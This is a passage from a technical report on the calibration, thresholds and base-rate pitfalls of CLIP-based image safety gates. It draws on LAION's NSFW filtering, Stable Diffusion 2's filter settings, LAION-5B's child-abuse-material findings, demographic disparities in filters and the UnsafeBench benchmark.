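The probability also depends on the number of descriptions. With two, any lead in cosine gives the higher-scoring description a probability above 0.5. With 1,000, if the other 999 tie for second place, the top description needs a lead of 0.069 to reach 0.5. A probability of 0.9 therefore corresponds to different cosine leads in a 1,000-class recognition test and in a two-description gate.

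### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling divides every cosine by τT instead of τ, where T is a single number fitted on labelled examples. With one unsafe and one safe description, the probability becomes

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{c_u-c_s}{\tau T}\right)}$$

The fitting procedure picks the T that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. This penalty is largest when the model is confident and wrong, so an overconfident model gets a T above 1, which pulls its probabilities towards 0.5.

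With two descriptions, the probability rises with the gap c<sub>u</sub> − c<sub>s</sub> for any positive T. Temperature scaling therefore keeps the images in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged, so only the stated confidence changes. At a T of 1.55, a gap of 0.03 gives a probability of 0.87 rather than the unscaled 0.95.

Temperature scaling can still change which images a gate blocks. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 0.022 when T is 1 and 0.034 when T is 1.55. An operator who rescales the probabilities but keeps the threshold at 0.9 therefore lets through the image with a gap of 0.03. Lowering the threshold to 0.805 restores the original cutoff of 0.022. A raw cosine gate, such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker, has no temperature to adjust.

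With three or more descriptions, temperature scaling doesn't change each image's top description, but it can change how images rank by their probability of being unsafe. Suppose a gate uses one unsafe description and two safe ones. In image A, the unsafe description's similarity is higher than those of the safe ones by 0.01 and 0.10. In image B, it is higher than both by 0.018. At a temperature of 1, B has the higher probability of being unsafe, 0.75 against 0.73. At 1.55, A has the higher probability, 0.66 against 0.61. Operators who rescale a gate with several descriptions, such as SafeCLIP, should therefore recheck AUROC as well as the threshold.

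### How the good reputation arose and what qualified it

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP with six other families of image classifiers, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 object classes. The other families had trained on ImageNet's labels, while CLIP worked zero-shot from the class names. Minderer and colleagues concluded that CLIP was "well-calibrated given its accuracy", but later papers often repeat this finding without the qualification about accuracy.

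They also warned that ECE is hard to estimate. Sorting predictions into too few groups hides errors, while using too many leaves so few predictions in each group that chance differences look like errors. In one of their comparisons, the number of groups determined whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. They used 100 groups, Levine and colleagues used 10, and some later studies used 15, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. The ECE figures below are percentages, so 5% is the same as 0.05 in the earlier examples.

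Levine and colleagues tested whether a single temperature could calibrate a model on every task. For each of nine CLIP-type models, they fitted T on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name, then used the same T with different prompts and on three other datasets, with 10, 100 and 397 classes. The average ECE fell for all nine models. It fell from 6.3% to 2.2% for one model, and from 26.7% to 7.6% for the worst-calibrated model, which was trained on a much smaller collection of images.

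The best T was about the same across datasets and prompts for a given model, but differed between models, at about 1.55 for one and 1.35 for another. An operator who replaces the encoder therefore needs to fit T again. The shared temperature reduced the error less than temperatures fitted separately with labels from each dataset, leaving it 1.8 to 3.4 times as high.

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023) found that the 2021 result, which came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's own image-text pairs, depended largely on the training data. They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models, including many trained on data from LAION, with 127 ImageNet classifiers. Models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION's data were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers. Even models with similar accuracy could differ in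 calibration if they had trained on different subsets.

More encouragingly, they also found that fitting T on half of ImageNet's validation photographs also improved the CLIP models' calibration on shifted collections, such as artistic renditions and photographs selected to fool a standard classifier. The other classifiers did not benefit as clearly on the photographs selected to fool a classifier. After scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy.

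### How far one temperature carries

*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 35 models, including SigLIP. After temperature scaling, the average ECE was 5% for these models and 15% for ImageNet classifiers. Scaling had increased the classifiers' error.

They then changed the calibration data in several ways. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, reduced the error on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. For narrow categories such as "backpack", a temperature fitted on broad categories such as "bag" worked almost as well as one fitted on the narrow categories. A temperature fitted with a single prompt also worked with other prompts, including some written by a language model. The remaining error depended on both the visual distance between the calibration and test images and the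 similarity of their label lists. This suggests calibrating a gate on data whose images and descriptions both resemble those in its traffic.

The error levelled off after only 40 to 50 randomly chosen calibration images, even in tests with 345 or 1,000 classes, where most classes had none. This makes sense because temperature scaling estimates only one number.

Tu and colleagues also tried calibration without real labelled images. They used the language model GPT-3 to describe each class and Stable Diffusion to generate images from the descriptions, then fitted T on those images. On sketches of objects, this lowered the average ECE from 17% to 7%, although ECE was still 12% for classes of living things. An operator could use the same method for a safety gate, but would have to generate unsafe images and check that each one violated the policy. An image generator's built-in filter might also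 block some of them.

Evidence on SigLIP is mixed. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) extended their earlier study in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* and report that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a large SigLIP model from 7% to 4%, and that of a large CLIP model from 6% to 5%. *Language as a Label* (2025), which classified everyday postures, found that a single shared temperature worked less well for SigLIP than for two CLIP-type models. It attributes this to SigLIP's training, which never compares descriptions with one another. The two results may be compatible, because the posture study suggests that SigLIP may need its own scaling.

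Some models remained poorly calibrated after temperature scaling. ViTamin-L, a newer image-text model, had the highest accuracy in the extended study's comparison of training methods, at 79%, but scaling only reduced its ECE from 21% to 17%. Filtering the training data did not reliably improve calibration either. Among models of the same size, one trained on a filtered collection of 2 billion pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2 billion unfiltered pairs from LAION (70% against 64%), but had a higher ECE after scaling (7% against 5%). An operator can't assume that the most accurate encoder also has the most reliable probabilities.

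### Tuned prompts lose the calibration

Many developers adapt CLIP before using it. Prompt tuning leaves both encoders unchanged but replaces the words "a photo of a" with numbers learned from a few labelled images per class, so the resulting classifier is no longer zero-shot. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) showed that this and two other kinds of adaptation worsen calibration under distribution shift. With CoOp, an early prompt-tuning method, accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet rose from 57.2% to 58.4%, but ECE rose from 4.8% to 6.6%.

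They traced the problem to the range of the scaled cosines, meaning the difference between an image's highest and lowest. Training rewards higher probabilities for the correct class, and once that class scores highest, widening the range can raise its probability further. The overall size of the scores doesn't explain the problem well, because adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

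In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) split the classes in each of 11 datasets in half, tuned prompts on one half with 16 images per class, and tested on both. Tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes used in tuning and overconfident on new ones. The table gives the average ECE for three tuning methods, with and without ordinary temperature scaling.

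| Method | Trained classes | Trained classes, scaled | New classes | New classes, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.6% | – | 4.4% | – |
| CoOp | 6.4% | 3.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| MaPLe | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| KgCoOp | 6.0% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

On new classes, temperature scaling only partly corrected CoOp's calibration and made the other two methods' calibration worse. The earlier finding that one temperature carries over to other classes came from models with untuned prompts, and this table suggests that the temperature can fail to carry over after tuning. Some of the difference in ECE may be due to chance, because the two rows of results probably come from separate training runs. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, yet CoOp's reported accuracy on trained classes is 81.0% without scaling and 83.1% with it.

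Sharifdeen and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One rewards a large and consistent lead for the correct class, and the other keeps the average and spread of the tuned text embeddings close to those of the original CLIP. This reduced CoOp's calibration error on new classes to 4.8%, nearly the zero-shot level. It recovered only a little of the lost accuracy on those classes, which was 69.3%, compared with 74.3% for zero-shot CLIP.

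A developer who watches only accuracy can miss rising calibration error. Lv and colleagues tracked one tuning method on photographs of cars and found that accuracy on trained classes levelled off while the scores kept moving away from the original CLIP's and calibration error rose. Their correction shrinks an image's scores more the further those scores have moved. A refined version reduced ECE on new classes from 5.3% to 4.2%, averaged over 11 datasets and five tuning methods. An older correction based on the distances between class names increased the error for four of the five methods.

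### Tuning on each image as it arrives

Test-time prompt tuning uses no labels. For each new image, it creates altered copies, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and adjusts the prompt to make their average prediction more confident. The method therefore optimizes directly for confidence, whether or not the prediction is right.

In *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that test-time tuning raised average accuracy across 11 datasets from 64.0% to 65.2%, but also raised average ECE from 4.3% to 11.3%. To find the source of the error, they kept the tuned model's chosen class but replaced its confidence with zero-shot CLIP's confidence for the same image. ECE fell sharply, which suggested that inflated confidence was the main cause. Their fix finds a temperature for each image that brings the tuned confidence close to the zero-shot confidence.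 It returned ECE to 4.3% without changing accuracy.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) also uses the original prediction as a reference, but corrects predictions only for images whose probabilities became more concentrated after tuning. Because these repairs use the original model's calibration as the standard for the tuned model, that calibration matters more than it did in 2021, and any errors in it would carry over to the tuned model.

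Temperatures that vary from image to image also create a problem for gates, because they can change the order of inputs even with two descriptions. An image with a gap of 0.03 and a T of 2 gets a probability of 0.82, while one with a gap of 0.02 and a T of 1 gets 0.88, so the second ranks higher despite its smaller gap.

One of Murugesan and colleagues' repairs rescales each image's scores to span the same range as its zero-shot scores. With only two descriptions, the range is the gap between their scores, so the repair restores the original gap and keeps only tuning's effect on which description scores higher. If tuning had improved the ranking of images without changing their top description, the repair would undo that improvement. This doesn't affect accuracy in object recognition, where only the top class counts, but it can change the decisions of a gate with a threshold of 0.9, which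 depend on the size of the gap.

### Why a low average error can hide a bad gate

Temperature scaling can't correct a score that is biased towards one description. With two descriptions, a gap of zero gives a score of 0.5 at every temperature. Suppose the operator's wording biases the scores, so that half of the images with a gap of 0.015 are unsafe, and fewer are at smaller gaps. An image with a gap of 0.01 scores 0.73 at a T of 1 and 0.66 at a T of 1.55, and no positive T brings it below 0.5, although most such images are safe. Subtracting a fitted offset of 0.015 from the gap would correct this without changing how the images rank. Biases towards and against individual class names can partly average out in a test with hundreds of classes, but not in a gate with two descriptions.

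The usual form of ECE can also hide errors, because it uses only the confidence in the top class. Suppose a gate gives 100 images a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, and 80 of them are. It gives another 100 images a probability of 0.1, and none of them is unsafe. For the second group the top class is "safe", with a confidence of 0.9, so the calculation can put all 200 images in one bin. The gate is right about 180 of them, or 90%, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero. But if the gate blocks images at 0.9, 20% of the images it blocks are safe, twice the 10% that the score implies. An operator should compare the probability of "unsafe" directly with the share of images that are unsafe.

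Even then, an average over all images says little about the few near the threshold. Suppose a gate handles 10,000 images and gives 9,900 of them a probability of 0.001, which is accurate. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.9, but only 50 are unsafe. The ECE is

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000}\times|0.5-0.9|=0.004$$

or 0.4%, less than a tenth of the 5% that Tu and colleagues reported for vision-language models after scaling. Half of the blocked images are still safe. The recognition tests spread their images fairly evenly over many classes, so they rarely face this situation. In a gate's traffic, unsafe images may be rare, and correct probabilities also need an adjustment for the new base rate.

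The extended study by Tu and colleagues includes a test that is closer to a gate's task, though it doesn't concern safety. The models had to separate photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from photographs of other things, using the highest softmax probability as the score. The large SigLIP model had a low calibration error in recognition (an ECE of 4% after scaling) and a good AUROC of 0.91 on this test, but at the cut-off where it accepted 95% of the ImageNet photographs, it also accepted 40% of the others.

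The small samples that are enough to fit a temperature are too small to set a threshold. If an operator wants to block at most 1% of safe images and has 50 safe examples, the right threshold would block an average of only 0.5 of them. Even if a threshold blocks none of the 50, its true false-positive rate could be almost 6%. The operator needs hundreds or thousands of safe examples, because only those with the highest scores help set the threshold.

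Better ranking can also matter more than better calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two classifiers that could decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, when their confidence was low. One had a classification error 8 percentage points lower than the other, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The more accurate classifier had a lower total penalty unless the models declined more than 70% of images. The penalties are different for a gate, but an operator choosing between encoders should likewise compare errors at the intended operating point before comparing ECE.

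None of these studies measured the calibration of CLIP or SigLIP on safe and unsafe images. The closest measurement is by Weng and colleagues, whose generative models had errors of 11% and 16% on two safety benchmarks, compared with the roughly 5% typical of scaled CLIP models in object recognition. The models and the tasks both differ, so this comparison can't show how well calibrated a CLIP gate would be.

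Weng and colleagues ranked inputs by how much the score changed with the wording of the instruction. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the models misclassified 44% to 53% of the tenth of inputs whose scores varied most, compared with 13% to 40% of the tenth whose scores varied least. These results suggest a check that the operator of a CLIP gate could try, which is to score each image with several wordings of the unsafe description and send images with widely varying scores to a human reviewer. This check would not be enough alone, because a score can be stable across wordings and still be wrong, as it was for up to 40% of the inputs in the least variable tenth.

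## LAION's web-scale filters and the effect of rare unsafe content

When unsafe images are rare, most of the images a gate blocks can be safe, even if the gate did well in testing. LAION's datasets show this effect. LAION ran CLIP-based filters over billions of images from the open web, published the scores and, in one case, checked a sample by hand.

### A cut-off for captions

In August 2021, LAION released LAION-400M, a list of about 413 million web images with descriptions taken from web pages. LAION used CLIP ViT-B/32 to compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its description, and dropped every pair below 0.3. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, reports that the team tried several cut-offs and judged how well the texts fitted the images. Cut-offs of 0.28 and 0.29 also looked acceptable in many cases, but the team chose 0.3 to be cautious.

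This filter applies a threshold to raw cosine similarity, as a raw cosine safety gate does, but it removes pairs that score too low instead of too high. The score measures how well the caption matches the picture, not safety, so a pornographic picture with an accurate caption scores high, while a harmless picture with a useless caption scores low.

To build LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English captions and used 0.26, with a multilingual version of CLIP, for all others. This step removed about 90% of 50 billion images. DataComp, a later benchmark for comparing web-data filters, instead fixed the share of pairs to keep. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note that keeping the top 30% required a cut-off of 0.281 with CLIP ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. Anyone who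 switched to the larger encoder and kept the cut-off at 0.281 would have discarded more pairs than intended.

### A tag based on the two closest words

LAION used a separate zero-shot classifier to give each image in LAION-400M a safety tag. The classifier compared the image with a list of category words, some harmless ("selfie", "landscape") and some sexual ("porn", "sex"), and found the two closest words. The tag was "NSFW" if both were sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was.

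This rule has no threshold. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.27 with "porn", 0.25 with "sex" and 0.24 with "selfie". It gets the NSFW tag, and would still get it if all three cosines fell by 0.1. But if the list also included "bedroom", and the image had a cosine of 0.26 with that word, the tag would change to UNSURE. An operator can trade one kind of error for the other only by editing the list or deciding whether to treat UNSURE as unsafe.

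LAION removed a tagged image only if its caption or its closest categories also suggested children or animals. All other tagged images stayed in the dataset, where users could filter them out. Schuhmann's team then checked 3,456 samples by hand.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4 | 8 |
| Safe | 73 | 3,371 |

Only 0.35% of the images were unsafe. The tag wrongly flagged 2.1% of the safe images, and only 5% of the images it flagged were unsafe. Schuhmann described the tag as conservative, meaning that it was intended to reduce misses even if that produced more false positives, but it missed 8 of the 12 unsafe images. With so few unsafe images, the true miss rate could be between about 35% and 90%.

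The announcement does not specify whether UNSURE counted as flagged, but it probably did, because the classifier flagged 2.2% of the sample, whereas *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) reports that less than 1% of the whole dataset has the NSFW tag. If UNSURE did count, a user who removed only the images tagged NSFW would have missed even more.

The 8 misses in 3,456 samples correspond to nearly a million images in a dataset of 413 million, though Schuhmann considered the tagging errors unimportant because unsafe images made up less than 1% of the data. LAION later used a stronger encoder and a text filter to remove about 6 million more pairs, "probably with a high false positive rate", according to the dataset's Hugging Face page. The rate of unsafe images in the hand check suggests that the dataset had about 1.4 million of them, so at most about a quarter of the 6 million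 removed pairs could have been unsafe by the same definition.

### What the first audit found

Within weeks of the release, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed ordinary words such as "Asian", "Indian", "aunty" and "Latina" into LAION's search page and got back pornographic images, including depictions of rape. A search shows the closest matches out of hundreds of millions, so a base rate well below 1% is enough to fill a page of results. The searches therefore prove that explicit images passed the filters, but they don't measure how often.

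Birhane and colleagues also searched for captions containing certain words, such as "Desi", which refers to people and things from South Asia. They kept the pairs whose caption or web address included a sexual keyword.

| Word in the caption | Pairs with a sexual keyword | UNLIKELY | UNSURE | NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 11,782 | 79% | 19% | 1% |
| Nun | 2,761 | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Latina | 10,658 | 38% | 54% | 9% |

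The 79% is not a miss rate, because an image can match a keyword and still be safe. The list included "hot", and if the search also matched parts of words, "photo" and "hotel" would have counted as matches. The differences between the rows could come from the classifier or the keywords, and someone would have to look at the images to separate the two.

### A detector trained on data that were 40% unsafe

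For LAION-5B, the team replaced the tag with a trained head on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings, which gives a probability, called p_unsafe, that the image is sexual. The team collected training data by searching LAION-400M for images close to keywords in five categories and adding artwork from other collections. Of the roughly 682,000 training images, 40% belonged to the three unsafe categories.

Schuhmann and colleagues give error rates only for an earlier detector that did not use CLIP. On 5,000 test images, 60% of them unsafe, it caught 96.45% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones, which implies a precision of 95%. At the 0.35% base rate in the hand check, the same error rates would give a precision of 4%.

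The 8% false-positive rate did not carry over to the final detector on web images either, since that detector flagged only 3% of LAION-5B, safe and unsafe images combined. UnsafeBench, a later benchmark, tested it on labelled photographs and generated images.

### How the base rate determines precision

Suppose a share π of inputs is unsafe, and the gate blocks a share T of the unsafe inputs (the true-positive rate, or 1 minus the miss rate) and a share F of the safe ones. Out of N inputs, it correctly blocks πTN and wrongly blocks (1 − π)FN, so

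$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

The table shows a gate that detects 90% of unsafe inputs and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones, for every 100,000 inputs.

| Base rate | Unsafe inputs blocked | Safe inputs blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36,000 | 3,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The gate separates safe from unsafe inputs equally well in all three rows. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the blocked inputs to be unsafe. Improving detection would raise precision very little, since a gate that caught every unsafe input but still blocked 5% of safe ones would have a precision of only 2%.

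Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, the search for attacks in computer logs, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a system produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 still raises about 10 false alarms, a third of all its alarms. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such systems.

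Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect for detectors that read records of an AI agent's tool use and flag sessions in which an attacker took control. The same arithmetic applies to embedding gates, although these detectors are trained. The table shows two of the detectors. The precision at 2% is published, and the values at 1% and 10% are calculated from the published error rates.

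| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% | At 2% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 8% | 31% |
| Sequence model | 0.94 | 68% | 4.5% | 13% | 24% | 63% |

At a 2% attack rate, the first detector raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. The second detector's average precision over all thresholds fell from 0.70 at a 10% attack rate to 0.27 at 1%. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless session, with the first detector's precision at a 2% attack rate being 12% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 4% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. Similarly, an image gate could have much lower precision on a website with more swimwear, even if the base rate is the same.

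### Adjusting probabilities to a new base rate

If a detector's probabilities were correct at the old base rate, an operator can correct them for a new one without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unsafe are the odds given by the base rate, multiplied by how much more likely that input is among unsafe inputs than among safe ones. In a pure base-rate shift, only the first factor changes. If p is the old probability, π the old base rate and π′ the new one, the new probability p′ satisfies

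$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Charles Elkan derived an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). At a base rate of 40%, the odds of an unsafe input are 2 to 3, and at 1% they are 1 to 99, so the correction divides all odds by 66. A probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.12.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a way to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled data if the operator doesn't know it. The procedure starts with a guess, uses it to correct every probability, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, repeating until the value settles. The estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe or safe images look different in the new setting, or if the original probabilities were poorly calibrated.

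The correction never changes the order of inputs, so it can't improve AUROC. The operator can use it to work out how far to move the threshold. An input that scores 0.985 when calibrated to a 40% base rate has a 0.5 probability of being unsafe at a 1% base rate.

### Thresholds from costs and thresholds from F1

If C<sub>miss</sub> is the harm of passing an unsafe input and C<sub>block</sub> the harm of blocking a safe one, the earlier rule for minimising expected harm is to block when

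$$p'\ge\frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

In the earlier example, a miss was 19 times as harmful as a wrong block, which gives a threshold of 0.05 on the corrected probability. This threshold stays the same at every base rate, but the matching threshold on the uncorrected score rises as unsafe content becomes rarer. For a detector calibrated at a 40% base rate, the matching threshold is 0.78 at a base rate of 1% and 0.97 at 0.1%.

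Developers often choose the threshold that maximises F1 instead. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate in one number:

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F+\pi}$$

As π falls, the term with F makes up more of the denominator, so a high F1 requires fewer false positives. In the first worked example, the gate could be set to either of two thresholds. At 0.26, it detects 81% of unsafe images and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. At 0.20, it detects 92% of unsafe images and wrongly blocks 12% of safe ones.

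| Base rate | F1 at a threshold of 0.26 | F1 at a threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.13 |

A developer who maximises F1 on a balanced test set picks a threshold of 0.20. In traffic that is 1% unsafe, precision is 7% at that threshold, compared with 45% at 0.26.

F1 also doesn't account for how harmful each error is. At a 1% base rate, 0.20 is still the better threshold for an operator who considers a miss more than 99 times as harmful as a wrong block. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) shows that as events become very rare, maximising F1 can push the threshold to an extreme where the system always or never raises an alarm. It proposes measures that keep a fixed trade-off between the true-positive and false-positive rates. One objection is that if the harm from each error is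 fixed, the best threshold on the raw score should move as the base rate changes. Nikolopoulos replies that in some fields a miss does more harm the rarer the event is. Either way, the operator has to decide how harmful each error is, and maximising F1 sets the trade-off without using that judgement.

### From 0.1 to 0.98 in Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI used LAION's detector to remove sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users it had to prevent people from generating either children or pornography. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card*, the developers trained version 2.0 on images filtered at a p_unsafe of 0.1. A card for a related model in Microsoft's catalogue describes this value as conservative.

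Stable Diffusion 2.1 followed in December 2022, weeks after 2.0. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* lists another 55,000 training steps at a punsafe threshold of 0.1, then 155,000 at 0.98. For the smaller base model, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 further steps at 0.98, on top of its predecessor's 1.4 million at 0.1.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. After complaints, the company made the filter less aggressive and reported fewer false positives, but it gave no error rates for either setting. It thus found the filter's false positives through the behaviour of a model it had already trained on the filtered data.

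Stability AI probably changed its cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 because p_unsafe overstated the risk on web data. If p_unsafe had been accurate, a cut-off of 0.1 would mean that a miss is 9 times as harmful as a wrongly removed image, and 0.98 would mean that a wrongly removed image is 49 times as harmful as a miss. Stability AI is unlikely to have changed its priorities that much in a few weeks. The table applies the base-rate correction, assuming that the detector was calibrated on its training data and that 1% of the web images were unsafe. It includes two cut-offs that LAION chose in 2024.

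| Cut-off on p_unsafe | Use | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 0.45 | LAION's 2024 "safe" version | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | LAION's 2024 main version, combined with keywords | 22% |
| 0.98 | Final training stage of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43% |

On these assumptions, the first setting removed images with as little as a 1-in-600 chance of being unsafe, and the second weighted the two kinds of error almost equally. The corrected figures are rough because LAION found its safe training images by searching near keywords, so they were not a random sample of safe web images, and because nobody appears to have published a calibration test of p_unsafe on web data.

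### When one image in millions is illegal

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in LAION-5B to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and compared it with lists of digital fingerprints (hashes) from child-protection organisations and Thiel. It reported removing all 2,236 matches, many of them probably dead links (LAION, 2024).

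That is about one match per 2.6 million images. Even a detector that caught every match and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other images would produce about 2,600 false alarms for each correct detection. Hash matching avoids almost all false alarms because it flags only copies of known files, but for the same reason it can't find new material.

The detector had given most of the matches a p_unsafe above 0.99. They stayed in the dataset because LAION-5B only labelled sexual images, and the separate filters meant to remove illegal ones had missed them. For the new release, LAION removed images with a p_unsafe above 0.95 if their text also contained suspicious keywords. This removed 1.1% of the dataset. For a "safe" version, LAION removed everything above 0.45, a threshold it chose by looking at samples, which brought the total removed to 3.0%, or 176 million images. LAION concluded that current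 filters alone are not reliable enough to keep illegal material out of web-scale datasets, and recommended hash lists.

### Whose pictures the match filter removed

Hong and colleagues examined which pairs the caption filter kept in a 12.8-million-pair version of DataComp's data. The filter was set to keep 30% of all pairs. It kept 48% of those with English captions, which implies that it kept only about 20% of those in all other languages combined. Pairs from websites in Western countries generally passed more often than those from elsewhere. This gap was smaller, and sometimes absent, among pairs with English captions, so language explains part of it.

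Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people had lower pass rates than those that mentioned other groups. Hong and colleagues also ran face-analysis software on 100,000 images and studied about 11,000 that contained exactly one face. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Among children and teenagers, however, images labelled female passed more often. When a separate method grouped faces by race, those labelled Asian had the lowest pass rate and those labelled Black had the highest.

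These pass rates don't measure the filter's errors. Some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse captions, in which case the filter could be right to drop more of them. The group labels also come from software that makes mistakes, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Whatever the cause, the filtering leaves fewer training examples from groups that were often scarce already.

The audit also looked at what DataComp's earlier safety filter had let through. About 1% of the pairs checked came from websites that an internet-security service classed as containing pornography, nudity, extremism or violence. At that rate, the full set of 12.8 billion pairs would contain about 130 million from such sites. Most were probably harmless, since only 211 of about 4,100 such pairs had sexually explicit text. Of those 211, 11 also passed the caption filter. Hong and colleagues did not check the images,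 so some pairs with innocent captions may have had unsafe images.

### Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

Leu and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion's safety checker and found that it wrongly blocked 5.5% of photographs of women and 4.1% of photographs of men. The simplest explanation for such gaps is that safe pictures of one group score slightly higher on average, perhaps because the encoder learned to associate that group with sexual content.

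If the scores of safe pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a difference in average score of only 0.14 standard deviations is enough to produce the gap between women and men. Raising the threshold lowers both error rates but increases the ratio between them. The rate for women is 1.4% when the rate for men is 1%, and 0.16% when the rate for men is 0.1%.

Error rates can also differ between groups even when a given score corresponds to the same probability of unsafe content in each. In the first worked example, 90% of images at a cosine of 0.29 are unsafe, compared with 10% at 0.24 and 1% at 0.17. Suppose these percentages hold for two groups of 1,000 images each, but the groups have different numbers of images at each score.

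| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Images at 0.29 / 0.24 / 0.17 | 90 / 110 / 800 | 20 / 180 / 800 |
| Unsafe images | 100 | 44 |
| Miss rate at a threshold of 0.26 | 19% | 59% |
| False-positive rate at a threshold of 0.26 | 1% | 0.2% |

More of group B's unsafe images have ambiguous scores, so the gate misses more of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 for group B alone would reduce its miss rate to 18%, close to group A's, but would raise its false-positive rate to 17%. Equalising both error rates would require a score that better separates group B's safe and unsafe images.

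Separate thresholds also require the operator to know which group an input belongs to. LAION gave non-English captions their own encoder and cut-off, which was possible because software can usually identify a caption's language. The operator would have to infer the gender, age or race of people in photographs from the image, and errors would send some pictures to the wrong threshold.

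## UnsafeBench: from photographs to AI-generated images

LAION built its detector for images found on the web, but developers also use detectors like it to check pictures made by image generators. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares the same classifiers on both kinds of image. Some did worse on generated images and some did better, but part of each change comes from how the benchmark was built.

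### Hard cases from two sources

UnsafeBench takes its photographs from LAION-5B and its AI-generated images from Lexica, an online gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Qu and colleagues took 11 categories of unsafe content, including hate, violence, political content and spam, from OpenAI's policy for DALL·E. They turned these into 158 search phrases, some written by a language model, and used them to search both collections.

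Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 images. Two marked each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable (for example, too blurry to judge), and the third gave a further label when the first two disagreed. Removing the "not applicable" images left 10,146, about half from each source.

The safe images came from the same searches as the unsafe ones, so many of them resemble unsafe content. The later conference version of *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researchers wanted borderline examples. A gate therefore probably has a higher false-positive rate on these safe images than on ordinary pictures.

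### Q16 and its two tuned descriptions

The benchmark covers eight classifiers, of which only Stable Diffusion's safety checker is a zero-shot embedding gate. NSFW_Detector is the trained head that LAION used to compute p_unsafe. MultiHeaded puts five trained heads on CLIP embeddings, each for a different kind of unsafe content, and NudeNet is a nudity detector that doesn't use CLIP. Three others are generative vision-language models.

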